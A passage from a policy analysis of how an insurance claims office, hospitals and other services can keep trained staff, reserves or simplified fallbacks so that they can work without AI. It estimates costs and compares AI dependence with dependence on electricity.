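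The Watch level is cheap, at about €180,000 a year. Twenty unaided claims, at 28 minutes each, take an employee about a day and a half each quarter. That adds up to some 800 working days a year for all 140 employees, if an employee costs €50,000 for 225 days of work. The office can have a few people practise at a time while the AI handles the remaining claims. It shouldn't follow Park and colleagues' suggestion of an AI-free day each week for everyone at once. They assume that this would reduce output by about 20% on those days, but the claims office would leave almost four-fifths of its urgent claims undecided.

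Practice should concentrate on judgement. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' ability to scan instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of where the aeroplane was and diagnosing faulty instruments. For the claims office, this suggests that staff should spend more of their practice on doubtful claims and less on filling in forms.

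New employees need more than that. Singh and colleagues list several methods that institutions use, such as requiring people to complete a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it, or to commit to their own judgement before they consult it. Each of these methods slows new employees down at the stage when they already work most slowly.

Restoring capacity is much more expensive. Forty recruits and 14 trainers cost €2.7 million a year, and the office has to keep the recruits afterwards. By the end it would employ 342 more people than it does now, at about €17 million a year, and few insurers would agree to pay that to be able to do work the AI is already doing.

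A reserve would cost far less. The office could train 342 people with other jobs and call them back each year for their 80 practice claims. This would take each person about six days a year and cost around €440,000 a year in total, plus the original training. The reservists would have to be free when the office needed them, so they couldn't also be on a hospital's reserve list. The office could tell only from regular work samples whether six days a year is enough. Public money for the training might be justified, because part of the benefit goes to the workers and their next employers.

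At the Restrict level, the public gets slower or less accurate service. If a hospital may not extend its AI to a new kind of scan, some patients will wait longer and doctors may miss tumours that the AI would have found. A regulator should therefore first check whether the organisation can simplify its service instead. Suppose half of the office's urgent claims are small, and it plans to pay these without assessment in an emergency. The minimum then falls to 2,400 claims a day, the office needs 217 qualified employees, and its rebuild time drops from four and a half years to two. It would pay some false claims, but only if it had to use the plan.

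### The comparison with electricity

Modern societies can't run without electricity either, and hardly anyone regrets it. A country that kept training lamplighters in case it gave up electric light would have wasted its money. Perhaps in fifty years people will regret dependence on AI just as little. People may also use the time they save well. In an extension of Park and colleagues' model, people who delegate one skill and spend the time on another become slightly more capable overall, though the gain disappears once AI can do the second skill as well.

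People might want to stop using AI for reasons that don't apply to electricity. An AI system may decide which claimant gets paid or which patient needs a second scan, and people may come to disagree with its decisions or be unable to tell whether they are right. Another supplier's model may have the same faults, so they need someone who can make these decisions without AI. Countries also take precautions against losing electricity. Hospitals have generators, grid operators rehearse restarting the network, and engineers know how to repair it.

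This reply is convincing for services that make contestable judgements about people, such as benefits, insurance claims and much of medicine. It is weak for work that involves little judgement and is easy to check, such as transcribing telephone calls. For such work, AI is rather like electricity, and a second supplier or an ordinary program is enough protection.

It also does not cover services that people never provided by hand. A bank that uses AI to check millions of card payments, each within a fraction of a second, has no earlier workforce to rebuild. It could only fall back on fixed rules, or on a smaller service that blocks large payments until a person has checked them.

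The hardest cases are services in which AI does the work much better than people ever did. If a screening programme's AI finds cancers that two good radiologists would miss, more people would die if the programme returned to human readers, even with a coverage ratio above 1. A health ministry could reasonably accept lasting dependence in that service. The ministry would still need enough skilled radiologists to notice if the AI got worse, and they would need regular practice at reading scans without it.
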